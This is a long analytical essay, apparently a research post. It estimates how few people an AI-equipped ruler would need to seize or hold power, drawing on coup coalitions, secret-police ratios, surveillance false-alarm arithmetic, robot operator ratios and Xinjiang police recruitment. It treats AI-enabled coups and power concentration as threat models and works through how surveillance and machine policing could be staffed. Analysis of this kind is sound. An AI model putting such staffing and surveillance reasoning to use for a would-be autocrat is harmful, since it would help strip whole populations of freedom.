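A 2026 forum post about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, uses the phrase "minimum viable coalition" but does not give the coalition's size before or after Mythos. The post argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller, less expert group could attack important digital systems during a political crisis. Past coups have succeeded with few troops and good timing, so a well-timed attack might be enough to decide the outcome.

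It gives the coalition's purpose as "targeted disruption". Disrupting a state takes far fewer people than controlling one. Suppose that plotters in the invented country once needed 40 specialists to shut down the government's communications, and that with AI they need four. If they also need 2,000 soldiers to occupy the capital, the whole group shrinks from 2,040 to 2,004, less than 2 percent. They would also need people to restore communications after taking power.

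The post is mostly about labour and technical skill, so despite the name, this is not the winning coalition of political science. For example, a tool that replaces 36 hackers does not reduce the number of generals whose support a ruler needs.

The size of this coalition also depends on the defenders. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and gave it early to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. If they repair enough systems, the same attack could require more people. While access remains restricted, plotters also have to pressure, recruit or infiltrate whoever controls it, which adds people to the coalition. The post predicts that comparable models will spread, so this obstacle may be temporary. A figure for the minimum viable coalition would therefore apply only to a particular target at a particular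 time.

### Plotters, minds and staff

Forethought gives an estimate lower than 25, "a very small group, or just a single person". This is best read as a lower limit on the number of plotters, because Forethought did not reach it by adding up jobs and subtracting those that machines could fill.

Another small number counts AI minds rather than people. In a 2025 podcast, one AI forecaster imagined a future with one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AI systems. He concluded that about ten minds would decide almost everything, though multiplying his ranges gives anything from one to fifteen. This counts all the copies of one system as a single mind. Each mind could be controlled by one chief executive, a large organisation, or nobody. The forecaster said that nobody can yet choose what values such minds have, because the alignment problem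 remains unsolved, whereas the 23 percent estimate assumes that it has been solved.

All these figures can be checked against a list of the jobs in a dictatorship. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, names censors, propagandists, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats. The robot-army calculation includes none of these, only the people who build and service machines that could replace some of the police. It also leaves open who would decide which houses the robots should go to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of what it would take to monitor a population covers surveillance but little else.

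The published figures also leave out how the population might use AI against the ruler. According to *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but it also gives activists ways to organise, resist and hold governments to account. Suppose that tenfold automation had cut the invented country's police and watchmen to 18,400. If the same technology doubled the work of policing the opposition, the ruler would need 36,800. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to use real numbers in this calculation.

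The table compares the published figures. Only "a few battalions", which 80,000 Hours takes from past coups, describes something people have done.

| Figure | What it counts | Seizing or holding control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 percent, doubled to about 1 in 200 (forum thread) | Workers who build and service a robot army, as a share of Americans fit for military service | Seizing | Surveillance, command, suppliers, and how many robots the ruler needs |
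| 5 percent (reply in the thread) | The same kind of workforce, compared with serving troops | Seizing | The same things, and a stated size for the armed forces |
| 1.5 million (another reply) | 1 in 200 of all Americans, from a misreading of the first figure | Seizing | The original total, which was about 539,000 |
| A few battalions (80,000 Hours) | Soldiers who took an active part in past coups | Seizing | Forces that stood aside, and the officials who kept the country running |
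| A very small group or one person (Forethought) | People who stage a coup with advanced AI | Mainly seizing | Upstream labour, and any staff needed until machines can maintain themselves |
| Fewer than 25, with a probability of 23 percent (nonplus) | People who end up controlling humanity's future | Holding, worldwide | Everyone who works for them |
| More than 50 percent (*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*) | The chance that stable autocracy is the default outcome | Holding | Any number of rulers or staff |
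| "Minimum viable coalition", no number given (forum post) | People needed to disrupt important digital systems | Seizing | Troops, officials, and everyone needed after the disruption |
| About ten minds (podcast) | Separate AI systems that make most decisions | Holding | The people who direct, supply and maintain those systems |

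## People needed to watch a population

The Gestapo, the secret police of Nazi Germany, had far fewer officers than its reputation suggests. In *Social Penetration and Police Action*, the historian Mallmann finds one officer for every 25,000 people in Prussia in 1935, and one for about 10,500 in the more industrial Saxony a year or two later. The historian Frank McDonough counts 16,000 active officers for 66 million people, or one for about 4,100, in History Hit's *How Accurate is the Popular Perception of the Gestapo?* (2018). Some sources, such as the University of Sheffield's magazine New Histories (2011), give one for every 2,000. That ratio may come from the Gestapo's 31,374 officers in January 1944, since 66 million divided by that number is about 2,100. But Mallmann points out that those officers worked across almost all of Europe, so many were not watching Germans.

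East Germany's Ministry for State Security (MfS), the Stasi, was far larger. It had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, informants who agreed to work for it under cover, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei 2024) puts the full-time staff at one for every 165 people in 1989. There was about one collaborator for every 90 citizens, according to *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, a guide by Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv.

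Pei's main subject is China, which publishes no figure for its political police. He searched local yearbooks and police histories and found the sizes of a few units, such as 40 officers in the city of Puyang (2.4 percent of its police) and 24 in a district of Urumqi (5.7 percent). Assuming that 3 to 5 percent of all Chinese police do this work, he estimates that there are 60,000 to 100,000 such officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. The estimate depends heavily on that assumed percentage, but even if the true percentage were twice as high, China's political police would be far smaller than the Stasi relative to population. Pei told China Leadership Monitor (2024) that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match the Stasi's ratio. It has about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds.

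The table applies these ratios to the invented country of 50 million.

| Service | People per officer or informant | Number for 50 million people | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestapo, Prussia 1935 (Mallmann) | 25,000 | 2,000 | Officers only |
| Gestapo, Saxony 1936–37 (Mallmann) | 10,500 | 4,800 | Officers only |
| Chinese political police (Pei) | 14,000–23,000 | 2,200–3,600 | Specialist units, without the ordinary police who help them |
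| KGB, Soviet Union (Pei) | 595 | 84,000 | All officers, including those with no part in domestic spying |
| Stasi employees, 1989 (Pei) | 165 | 303,000 | The entire ministry |
| Stasi collaborators, 1989 (Bundesarchiv) | 90 | 556,000 | Informants who made a commitment to the Stasi |
| Chinese informants (China Leadership Monitor) | 90–140 | 350,000–550,000 | General informants, without those whom the police recruit for special work |

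### Why the ratios mislead

The Stasi figure covers everyone in the ministry. Gieseke writes in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* that its strict personnel rules applied to everyone from the kitchen help to the minister. The ministry also had departments for foreign intelligence and border control, and its own guard regiment. Pei therefore assumes that only half the staff spied on their own population. That would still mean about 150,000 people in the invented country, at least 40 times as many as China's ratio would give.

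The Chinese figure has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the ordinary station officers who do most of the routine watching for the political police. The specialists could not do their job without these officers, and in the city of Panshi, for instance, every station officer had to train for this work. Counting all 2 million Chinese police gives a ratio of about one to 700, which would mean 71,000 for the invented country. That is too many, because most of those officers spend most of their time on ordinary crime.

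The size of a secret police force does not show how many people a ruler needed. Thomson (2024), in *The German Democratic Republic*, traces the Stasi's growth to elite politics, because after Stalin's death the East German leadership stayed in place and purged its rivals. The counts are also uncertain. For the KGB, New Histories gives one agent for every 5,830 Soviet citizens, almost ten times as many citizens per agent as Pei gives. The magazine also mentions an extreme estimate of one Stasi agent for every 6.5 East Germans, or about 2.5 million people, many times the number in the Stasi's own files.

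The informant ratios for East Germany and China are much closer together than the officer ratios. About 1.1 percent of East Germans informed for the Stasi, and Pei estimates that 0.7 to 1.1 percent of Chinese people are informants. The two groups are not quite the same, since Stasi collaborators made a secret commitment and might infiltrate opposition groups, while Pei is counting the most general kind of Chinese informant. Most of the Chinese informants work without pay. Pei told China Books Review (2024) that few people are on the payroll, but a huge number do the job.

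The Gestapo relied on unpaid help too. Mallmann cites regional studies in which private denunciations led to 55 to 80 percent of the charges for offences such as listening to foreign radio. No law required people to inform, and most who did acted out of private quarrels, business rivalries or jealousy. Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, objects that this research has come to underestimate the Gestapo's own power. A neighbour's remark became politically significant only because the regime acted on it. The objection seems right, and it is compatible with the low number of officers, because a small force can act on many tips if courts, prisons and ordinary police support it.

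Neighbours could report a joke or a forbidden broadcast, but they seldom knew about an organised conspiracy, because conspirators hid from them. To find resistance groups, the Gestapo needed informers whom the members already trusted. Heinrich Müller, who later became head of the Gestapo, said in 1937 that the fight against communism would come to a standstill without such informers. Microphones and automated message searches could replace many of the neighbours, but trusted informers are harder to replace, particularly when a group meets in person and leaves its phones at home.

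### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom describes a way to do without informants in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He considers how a state could stop individuals from destroying cities if some future technology made that easy, though he acknowledges that such control could also protect despots from rebellion. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. The tag uploads everything it records to data centres, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer watches it and decides what to do. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

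Bostrom supposes that the system might one day cost $140 per person per year, and says that monitoring the whole world would then take less than 1 percent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, which was roughly 1.2 percent of world output at market exchange rates, or 0.8 percent after adjusting for price differences between countries. His claim therefore holds only on the second measure. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the equipment would cost.

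He does not say how many people each officer would watch, but the budget limits the number of officers. Monitoring the invented country would cost $7 billion a year. If all of that went on officers at $20,000 a year each, it would pay for 350,000, or one for every 143 people. Cameras, data transmission and computing would presumably take most of the money. If a tenth were left for officers, it would pay for 35,000, or one for every 1,430 people. At a rich country's wage of $70,000, the same tenth would pay for only 10,000.

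Each round-the-clock post takes 4.2 people, so about 8,300 of the 35,000 officers would be on duty at any moment. Together they could give each inhabitant about 14 seconds of attention a day. If they spent ten minutes on each recording, they could review 1.2 million a day, so the software could flag each wearer only about once every six weeks. People often shout, run and handle knives in ordinary life, and it isn't clear that a system sensitive enough to catch plotters would stay within that limit.

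Bostrom suggests in a footnote that citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send each anonymised recording to 100 random people and forward it to the authorities if at least ten thought it needed investigation. This would require fewer paid officers but much more work overall. At 1.2 million recordings a day, every inhabitant would have to spend about 24 minutes a day watching two or three of them. He also mentions a cheaper version in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. China's watch lists come closest to this. Pei estimates that two mass surveillance programmes list between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. The same share of the invented country's population would be about 260,000 to 450,000 people.

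### What software has taken over

The Stasi had one department for opening letters and another for tapping telephones. Computers now do what were the most labour-intensive parts of surveillance. They collect most of the material as it passes through a network, turn speech into searchable text, match faces and number plates against databases, and rank people or messages by how suspicious they look. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes this change in Chinese internet censorship, which thousands of party and police workers once did mostly by hand. By 2021 machine learning was helping these censors and had replaced some of them.

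People still do most of the work of confirming that a match is correct, interpreting what someone meant, and deciding what to do about it, but they do not always do it carefully. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems that governments and private customers have used. One of them, Lavender, had an error rate of 10 percent and was used by the Israeli military to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The military says that analysts checked each target against international law. Investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and verified only that the target was male, so the software in effect made decisions that were formally theirs.

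Xinjiang's policing platform, known as IJOP, gathers biometric, medical, location and communications data, some of it with advanced computer vision. Officials also type in reports, such as who has donated to a mosque. Yet according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, simple rules determine whom the police detain, not machine-learning predictions. A state can evidently run mass detention with crude software if it doesn't much care whether each detainee is dangerous.

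By late 2026 AI could also do much of the interpreting, since it can read a long file and summarise what is suspicious in it. Some human work remains for other reasons. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that China's rules for AI services require human review of politically sensitive functions. Pei says that local officials and informants still verify in person where people on the watch lists are, because a target can put on a mask or switch off a phone.

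### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 500 people in the invented country are plotting against the ruler. A system scores all 50 million inhabitants and flags 90 percent of the plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

- Plotters flagged: 0.90 × 500 = 450
- Innocent people flagged: 0.001 × 49,999,500 ≈ 50,000
- Chance that a flagged person is a plotter: 450 ÷ 50,450 ≈ 0.9 percent

The system is right about 99.9 percent of the population, but it flags 111 innocent people for every plotter. Innocent people outnumber plotters by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more alerts than all the plotters could. Bostrom thought the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but only after nuclear attacks had destroyed several cities.

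The number of analysts needed to review alerts depends heavily on how often the system raises new ones. At two hours each, reviewing one batch of 50,450 alerts would take 100,900 hours, or a year's work for 56 analysts who each work 1,800 hours. If the system produced a new batch of this size every day, the reviews would require about 20,500 analysts. Repeated scans would flag many of the same people again, so the real number would probably fall between these two.

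Watching suspects takes far more people than reading the alerts. Suppose the analysts dismiss 95 percent of the false alerts from a single scan and mistakenly dismiss 10 percent of the true ones. That leaves 2,500 innocent people and 405 plotters under suspicion. Pei says Chinese authorities may assign a team of five to watch one important target around politically sensitive dates. Watching all 2,905 suspects this way would take about 14,500 people, roughly 260 times the number of analysts who read the alerts.

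An AI that reviewed alerts as well as people do would replace the 56 analysts, or the 20,500 needed if alerts came daily, but it would send just as many suspects to the watchers. To reduce the number of watchers, it would have to review better than people do. If it dismissed 99.9 percent of the false alerts and kept the same 405 plotters, about 455 suspects would remain, and they would need fewer than 2,300 watchers. But if it relied on the same records as the first system, the same misleading evidence could lead it to the same errors. If it dismissed only half of the false alerts, more than 25,000 suspects would remain, and watching them would take about 127,000 people. Independent evidence helps most when the records are misleading, and getting it may require someone to visit the suspect or talk to the neighbours.

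A ruler could also arrest everyone the system flags without watching them first. At 20 seconds per alert, as in the reports about Lavender, one person could approve all 50,450 arrests in seven weeks. Surveillance would need almost no staff, but the police would have to arrest and guard 50,000 innocent people, and 50 plotters would still be free. The minimal staff for surveillance therefore depends on how many mistakes the ruler will accept.

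### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any ruler who uses a system to predict who is dangerous faces an unavoidable tradeoff, which they call the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". The system needs a threshold above which it flags someone. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but punishes more innocent people, who resent it, while raising it lets more real threats through. Having people check the alerts avoids some of the harm, but the alerts pile up, and the ruler loses the speed and scale that made AI attractive.

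They expect rulers to swing between the two errors, and their main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Health codes on people's phones turned red, sometimes without explanation, and confined them to their homes. Protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. The case is not strong evidence about political surveillance, because the codes were meant to find infections, which are far more common than plots, and the government was also under economic strain. In Henan, officials reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest, a deliberate abuse that a better threshold would not have prevented.

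Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma, because dissidents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data. This is their most important claim for staffing. They calculate that a system with 99 percent accuracy that scans a million people for ten real threats will wrongly flag thousands, and add that no amount of processing power can change this. The arithmetic is correct for a fixed error rate, but a more capable model might have a lower error rate and so wrongly flag far fewer people.

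A standard statistical model can show how much. Suppose the system gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of plotters and of innocent people each follow a bell curve of the same width. The further apart the curves are, the better the system can distinguish the two groups. Catching 90 percent of plotters while flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else means the averages are about 4.4 standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens when the ruler changes the threshold for flagging someone, and when a better system increases the distance to 6.

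| System and threshold | Innocent people flagged | Plotters caught | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, strict | 5,000 | 372 | 128 |
| Original system, as above | 50,000 | 450 | 50 |
| Original system, loose | 500,000 | 490 | 10 |
| Better model, strict | 50 | 447 | 53 |
| Better model, loose | 500 | 479 | 21 |

Catching another 40 plotters with the original system means flagging another 450,000 innocent people, while catching another 32 with the better model means flagging another 450. The ruler still has to choose between the two errors, so Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the dilemma never fully disappears. But the better model catches almost the same number of plotters with 50 false alarms instead of 50,000, and a few analysts could review those 50. The rarity of dissent therefore does not rule out a nearly complete surveillance state, though they call a perfect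 one "mathematically out of reach". Real scores may not follow bell curves so closely at the extremes, and nobody has shown that an existing system can separate plotters from everyone else even as well as the original system in the table.

Their second reason is stronger because it concerns the evidence available to the model. Once people learn that certain words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, and their scores move back towards everyone else's. A more capable model may detect subtler signs, but only if a sensor has recorded them. Bostrom's tag would record far more than a phone does, so hiding would be much harder. But somebody would have to deal with everyone who covered the camera or left the tag at home, who might be numerous at first.

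A ruler whose AI analyzed raw recordings would depend less on what local police chose to report. However, people would still decide which past cases to label as threats, and a model trained on those labels would copy their mistakes. With only 500 plotters in the country, the model would also have few confirmed cases to learn from, all of them people the police had caught. The ruler could estimate the false-alarm rate by investigating a sample of alerts. To estimate how many plotters the system had missed, he would have to investigate people it had cleared, and a random check would almost never find a plotter because there would be only one per million (50 among 50 million).

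China's watch lists avoid part of this problem because they cover whole categories of easily identified people, such as veterans and petitioners, instead of trying to predict rare plots. The state accepts that most of these people are harmless. AI is well suited to this kind of surveillance, and Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that it works far better for following known people than for picking unknown ones out of a crowd. The labour needed grows with the length of the list. Pei thinks the Chinese system works fairly well with slightly under 1 percent of the population on its lists, but could become overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1 percent into protest or other anti-government activity. In the invented country, that would be another 500,000 people to watch.

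## People needed to direct machines that use force

Once surveillance has identified suspects, somebody has to stop, search and arrest them, and break up any crowd that gathers to object. If machines did this work, the ruler would still need people to direct them. The number of people depends mainly on the operator ratio, which is the number of machines one person can supervise at a time.

The ratio gives the number of posts to fill. The figure of 4.2 people per round-the-clock post assumes that everyone works 40 hours every week of the year, so it leaves out holidays and sickness. Some real shift patterns became public after Edward Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles in February 2026 about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless-truck company Aurora uses 12-hour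 shifts and alternates between three and four working days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people can cover a post if they take no lunch breaks. Tesla's letter to Markey gives 7.5 hours at the desk per shift and at most five days in a row. Five such shifts a week come to 37.5 hours, so a post needs about 4.5 people. If holidays, sickness and retraining take up another tenth of working time, it needs about five.

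Suppose the invented country has 100,000 machines in use day and night. At 10 machines per operator, it needs 10,000 operators on duty at any time and employs 50,000 in total. At 100 machines per operator, those numbers fall to 1,000 and 5,000. Both totals are well below the 184,000 police and watchmen the country would have at British India's proportions, though they leave out supervisors, ground crews and mechanics. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 reduces the number of operators employed by 45,000, but raising it to 1,000 would remove only another 4,500. Beyond a certain point, better autonomy therefore matters less than the size of the rest of the staff.

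### Ratios in working fleets

The best public figure comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

This figure somewhat overstates how many cars each assistant supports, because the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per assistant on duty. If it takes five people to staff each of the 70 posts, Waymo needs about 350 assistants, one for every nine cars it owns.

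Delivery robots have a similar ratio. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, describes remote operators who each watch twenty pavement robots, sometimes more. If each robot needed help only 0.8 percent of the time, one person could in theory help 125 robots in turn. Operators watch far fewer, presumably because several robots get stuck at once and because freeing a wheel takes much longer than its share of the route suggests.

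Waymo's assistants answer questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car that meets something ambiguous sends a question, and an assistant answers within seconds, then takes the next question from any car in the fleet. The car drives itself throughout and often resolves the question before anyone replies. The ratio of 43 therefore depends on how rarely the cars send questions and how quickly people can answer, and it is little guide to how many machines a person could actively command. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much spare capacity the 70 assistants have.

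Remote assistants are also a small part of the workforce. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes models by researchers at George Washington University in which replacing taxis with robotaxis removes between 57 and 76 percent of frontline jobs. The remaining work moves to people who clean, repair and retrieve the cars and answer calls. The same cut would leave the invented country with 44,000 to 79,000 of its 184,000 police and watchmen. These figures are for taxis and depend on assumed staffing ratios, but they suggest that dividing a police force by 43 would underestimate the staff needed.

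Military drones are further from the civilian ratios. Steckler found in August 2026 that American drones still needed significant involvement from pilots, and if each drone needs its own pilot, the ratio is at best one drone per operator. The civilian figures come from machines that do nearly everything themselves, on streets where most people don't try to obstruct them.

### When many machines need help at once

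An average ratio of operators to machines works only if machines need help at different times. Suppose that each of the 100,000 machines works for ten hours, then stands still until an operator has spent three minutes fixing a problem. On an ordinary day, this keeps about 500 operators busy. If unrest spreads and each machine needs help after only one hour of work, keeping up would take about 4,800 operators.

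| | 10 machines per operator | 100 machines per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operators employed | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Operators on duty | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Operators busy on an ordinary day | 500 | 500 |
| Operators busy during unrest | 4,800 | 1,000, with a long queue |
| Machines working during unrest | 95,000 | 20,000 |

A thousand operators on duty can handle 20,000 requests an hour. Machines keep stopping faster than operators can restart them until only 20,000 are working, and each stopped machine then waits about four hours. If the problems also take twice as long to solve, the number working falls to 10,000. The larger staff could handle even that, but 95 percent of its operators would be idle on an ordinary day. A ruler who wants a low headcount would be tempted to staff for ordinary days, but most of his machines would then be stopped when he most needed them.

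On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that some of them asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

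City dispatchers dealing with the stopped cars called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco told the commission of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) thought such jams might be hard to untangle if assistants treat every car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He thought the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once.

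Fewer than 900 cars in one city had overloaded a team that also served Waymo's other cities. Part of the problem was Waymo's own requirement for confirmation checks. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the checks dated from its early deployment, when it had chosen to be especially cautious, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell all the cars in a district that the power is out. Designers can evidently prevent much of the overload once they know its cause, and a ruler's engineers could do the same for situations they foresaw.

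Waymo could also tell its cars to pull over and return to their depots. A ruler facing an uprising would not have that option, because withdrawing the machines would mean giving up control of the streets.

### Machines facing people who resist

Nobody in San Francisco was trying to stop the cars, but protesters who want to stop a machine can learn from one another what confuses it and repeat it in the next street. Engineers can respond with new software only after the event. Until then, requests for help would arrive at the same time from the places where the ruler is weakest.

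The work would also be slower. A remote assistant looking at a dark traffic light has one narrow question to answer, while an operator deciding whether a man is throwing something or waving to a friend may need to watch for a while and may want a second opinion. Sometimes the operator would have to take over completely. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, and they can't help any other car while they do so. If 5 percent of the invented country's machines needed steering through crowds at the same moment, they would occupy 5,000 operators, five times as many as would be on duty at 100 machines per operator.

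A robotaxi that gets no answer from its operator can pull over, which is nearly always safe, but if a machine guarding a ministry stops, the crowd gets in. Its designers could let it carry on without an answer, but it would then choose whom to hurt without human direction. A ruler who accepted that would need very few operators, just as a ruler who accepts false arrests needs very few analysts. However, his machines would sometimes attack his own officials or kill bystanders on camera. Whether such violence would keep people at home or bring more of them onto the streets is a separate question about how much force is enough.

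The operator ratio therefore depends partly on how many mistakes the ruler will tolerate. A ratio of 100 could mean that the machines are excellent, or that they are poor and he accepts their mistakes.

### Guarding the operators

The reply to Roff's 2016 essay on Duck of Minerva suggests that a few armed loyalists can watch over many unarmed operators in a handful of buildings. If so, a ruler need not worry much about how his operators feel. The reply adds that robots would make it easier to suppress protests without creating powerful symbols, because a machine has less need than an officer to protect itself and can rely more on nonlethal force.

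Suppose one guard watches every 20 operators on duty in the invented country. At 100 machines per operator, that takes 50 guard posts and 250 guards. At 10 machines per operator, it takes 2,500 guards. Either number is far smaller than a normal police force, so the ruler could choose the guards very carefully.

Companies already supervise remote staff in much the way the reply describes, without needing a dictatorship or new technology. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its assistants work at four sites, two of them in the Philippines. Waymo logs every interaction with a car, measures how quickly and accurately each person answers, and bans personal phones from the room. It immediately suspends anyone who makes a mistake.

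Strikes are harder to prevent than the reply implies. A guard can keep an operator at work but can't make them judge a scene quickly and well. On an ordinary day at a ratio of 100, only 500 of the 1,000 operators on duty are busy, so a few hundred could refuse to work with hardly any effect. During unrest, every operator who refuses leaves another 20 machines idle, so operators have the most power when they are most likely to sympathise with the crowd. Performance records would expose one person who worked slowly, but they would help much less if everyone slowed down together, since the ruler would have no trained replacements ready.

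The guards also cannot control operators who are at home. With five employees per post, four fifths of the operators are off duty at any time. They live among neighbours and relatives who may be protesting, and they can stay away from work. The ruler could house them in barracks, but that would take more guards and give the operators more time to conspire. He could instead hire operators abroad, as Waymo has done for about half of its assistants. They would have no relatives in the crowd, but a foreign government could close the building where they work.

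A few buildings are easier to guard than many, but also easier to sabotage. Waymo automatically passes work to another site when one fails. If the invented country had four equal sites at a ratio of 100, three could easily handle an ordinary day, but losing one during unrest would idle another 5,000 machines. Operators could also sabotage the machines by giving bad instructions. Developers say their cars reject unsafe advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Still, an engineer who can change the software on all the machines is far more dangerous than an operator, who deals with one machine at a time, under his own name, and can do limited damage before someone stops him.

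Leaks may be the weakest point. Banning phones prevents photographs, but thousands of people would still see what the machines did and could describe it. The digital record that lets loyalists supervise the operators would also document the government's violence in detail, and a single leaked copy could give protesters the symbols that the government hoped to deny them by using robots.

The suggestion is convincing about how few people would need to carry guns for the ruler, but less so about how few would need to cooperate, because 5,000 or 50,000 operators would still have to turn up and do the job properly.

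### Police recruitment in Xinjiang

China has bought a lot of automated surveillance technology, but in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live, it has increased the number of police the state needs. The region does not publish the size of its police force, so *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) relies on official recruitment documents. Zenz (2018) had already presented much of the research to a committee of the US Congress.

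Chen Quanguo became the region's Party secretary in August 2016. In his first twelve months the authorities advertised 100,680 security jobs, thirteen times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. About 86 percent were for assistant police, a job that requires little education. Most of these assistants were to work in and around small police stations, mainly on patrols and at checkpoints. In the densest parts of some cities, there was a station every 300 to 500 metres.

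Zenz and Leibold estimated the size of the whole force by starting from a guess at its size in 2007, assuming that the authorities filled 75 percent of the jobs they advertised, and subtracting 3 percent a year for people who left. This gave 478 police per 100,000 inhabitants in 2017, against an estimated 212 in China as a whole. The invented country would have 239,000 police at the first rate and 106,000 at the second. The national estimate looks slightly too high, because their total of 2.625 million police in a country of nearly 1.4 billion is closer to 190 per 100,000. The real gap may therefore have been wider.

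The recruitment drive coincided with heavy spending on technology. Investment in information technology in Xinjiang doubled between 2013 and 2014, to 10.1 billion yuan, and the government planned 24 billion for 2017. By 2016 Urumqi, the regional capital, had over 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 people to monitor them day and night. If those 1,000 worked in shifts, about 200 were on duty at a time, each with about 800 cameras. An estimated 86,000 people, including volunteers, worked in the system that divided the city into 6,281 patrolled zones. Software that replaced everyone monitoring the cameras would therefore have cut the combined staff by only about 1 percent.

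Zenz concludes that official accounts exaggerated what digital policing could do and that surveillance still relied on mass recruitment. Visitors in 2017 and 2018 saw unarmed assistants checking identity cards and searching phones by hand. Software can do more of this work now, but a person or machine still has to stop people and ask for their phones.

Riots in 2009 and later attacks led the government to want both more police and more technology, so the numbers do not show that the technology created a need for more police. The government may also have hired more people than the work required. Zenz and Leibold argue that giving Uyghurs police jobs was itself a way to keep the region stable. A ruler who hires people partly to win them over would have less reason to dismiss them when machines can do the work.

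### Facial recognition, protest and police hiring

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found signs that AI saves police labour. They matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of contracts for facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies bought more of it in the quarter after local unrest. A year after buying it, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

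Beraja and colleagues also tested whether police use of AI reduces unrest. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading, because police buy it where they have had trouble. The researchers therefore identified local weather conditions, such as the presence or absence of thunder, that help predict where unrest will occur on days when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, whose police already had more AI.

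An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought did not have this effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

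The evidence is good but not conclusive because, unlike the weather, the amount of AI that each police force owned was not random. In average weather, places where police had more AI and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because police kept buying them where they expected unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

The hiring finding is compatible with the one from Xinjiang because the two studies seem to count different people. The 344 prefectures studied by Beraja and colleagues hired an average of 59 police each per year, or about 20,000 in total, yet Xinjiang alone advertised nearly 98,000 police jobs in Chen's first twelve months. The prefecture figures must leave out most assistant police. AI could have reduced the recruitment of regular officers while local governments hired many low-paid assistants to act on its findings. Lower hiring also shrinks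 a force only if fewer people join than leave, and even after a department buys software, which can take as little as three months, its existing officers will take decades to retire.

### The Gaza barrier

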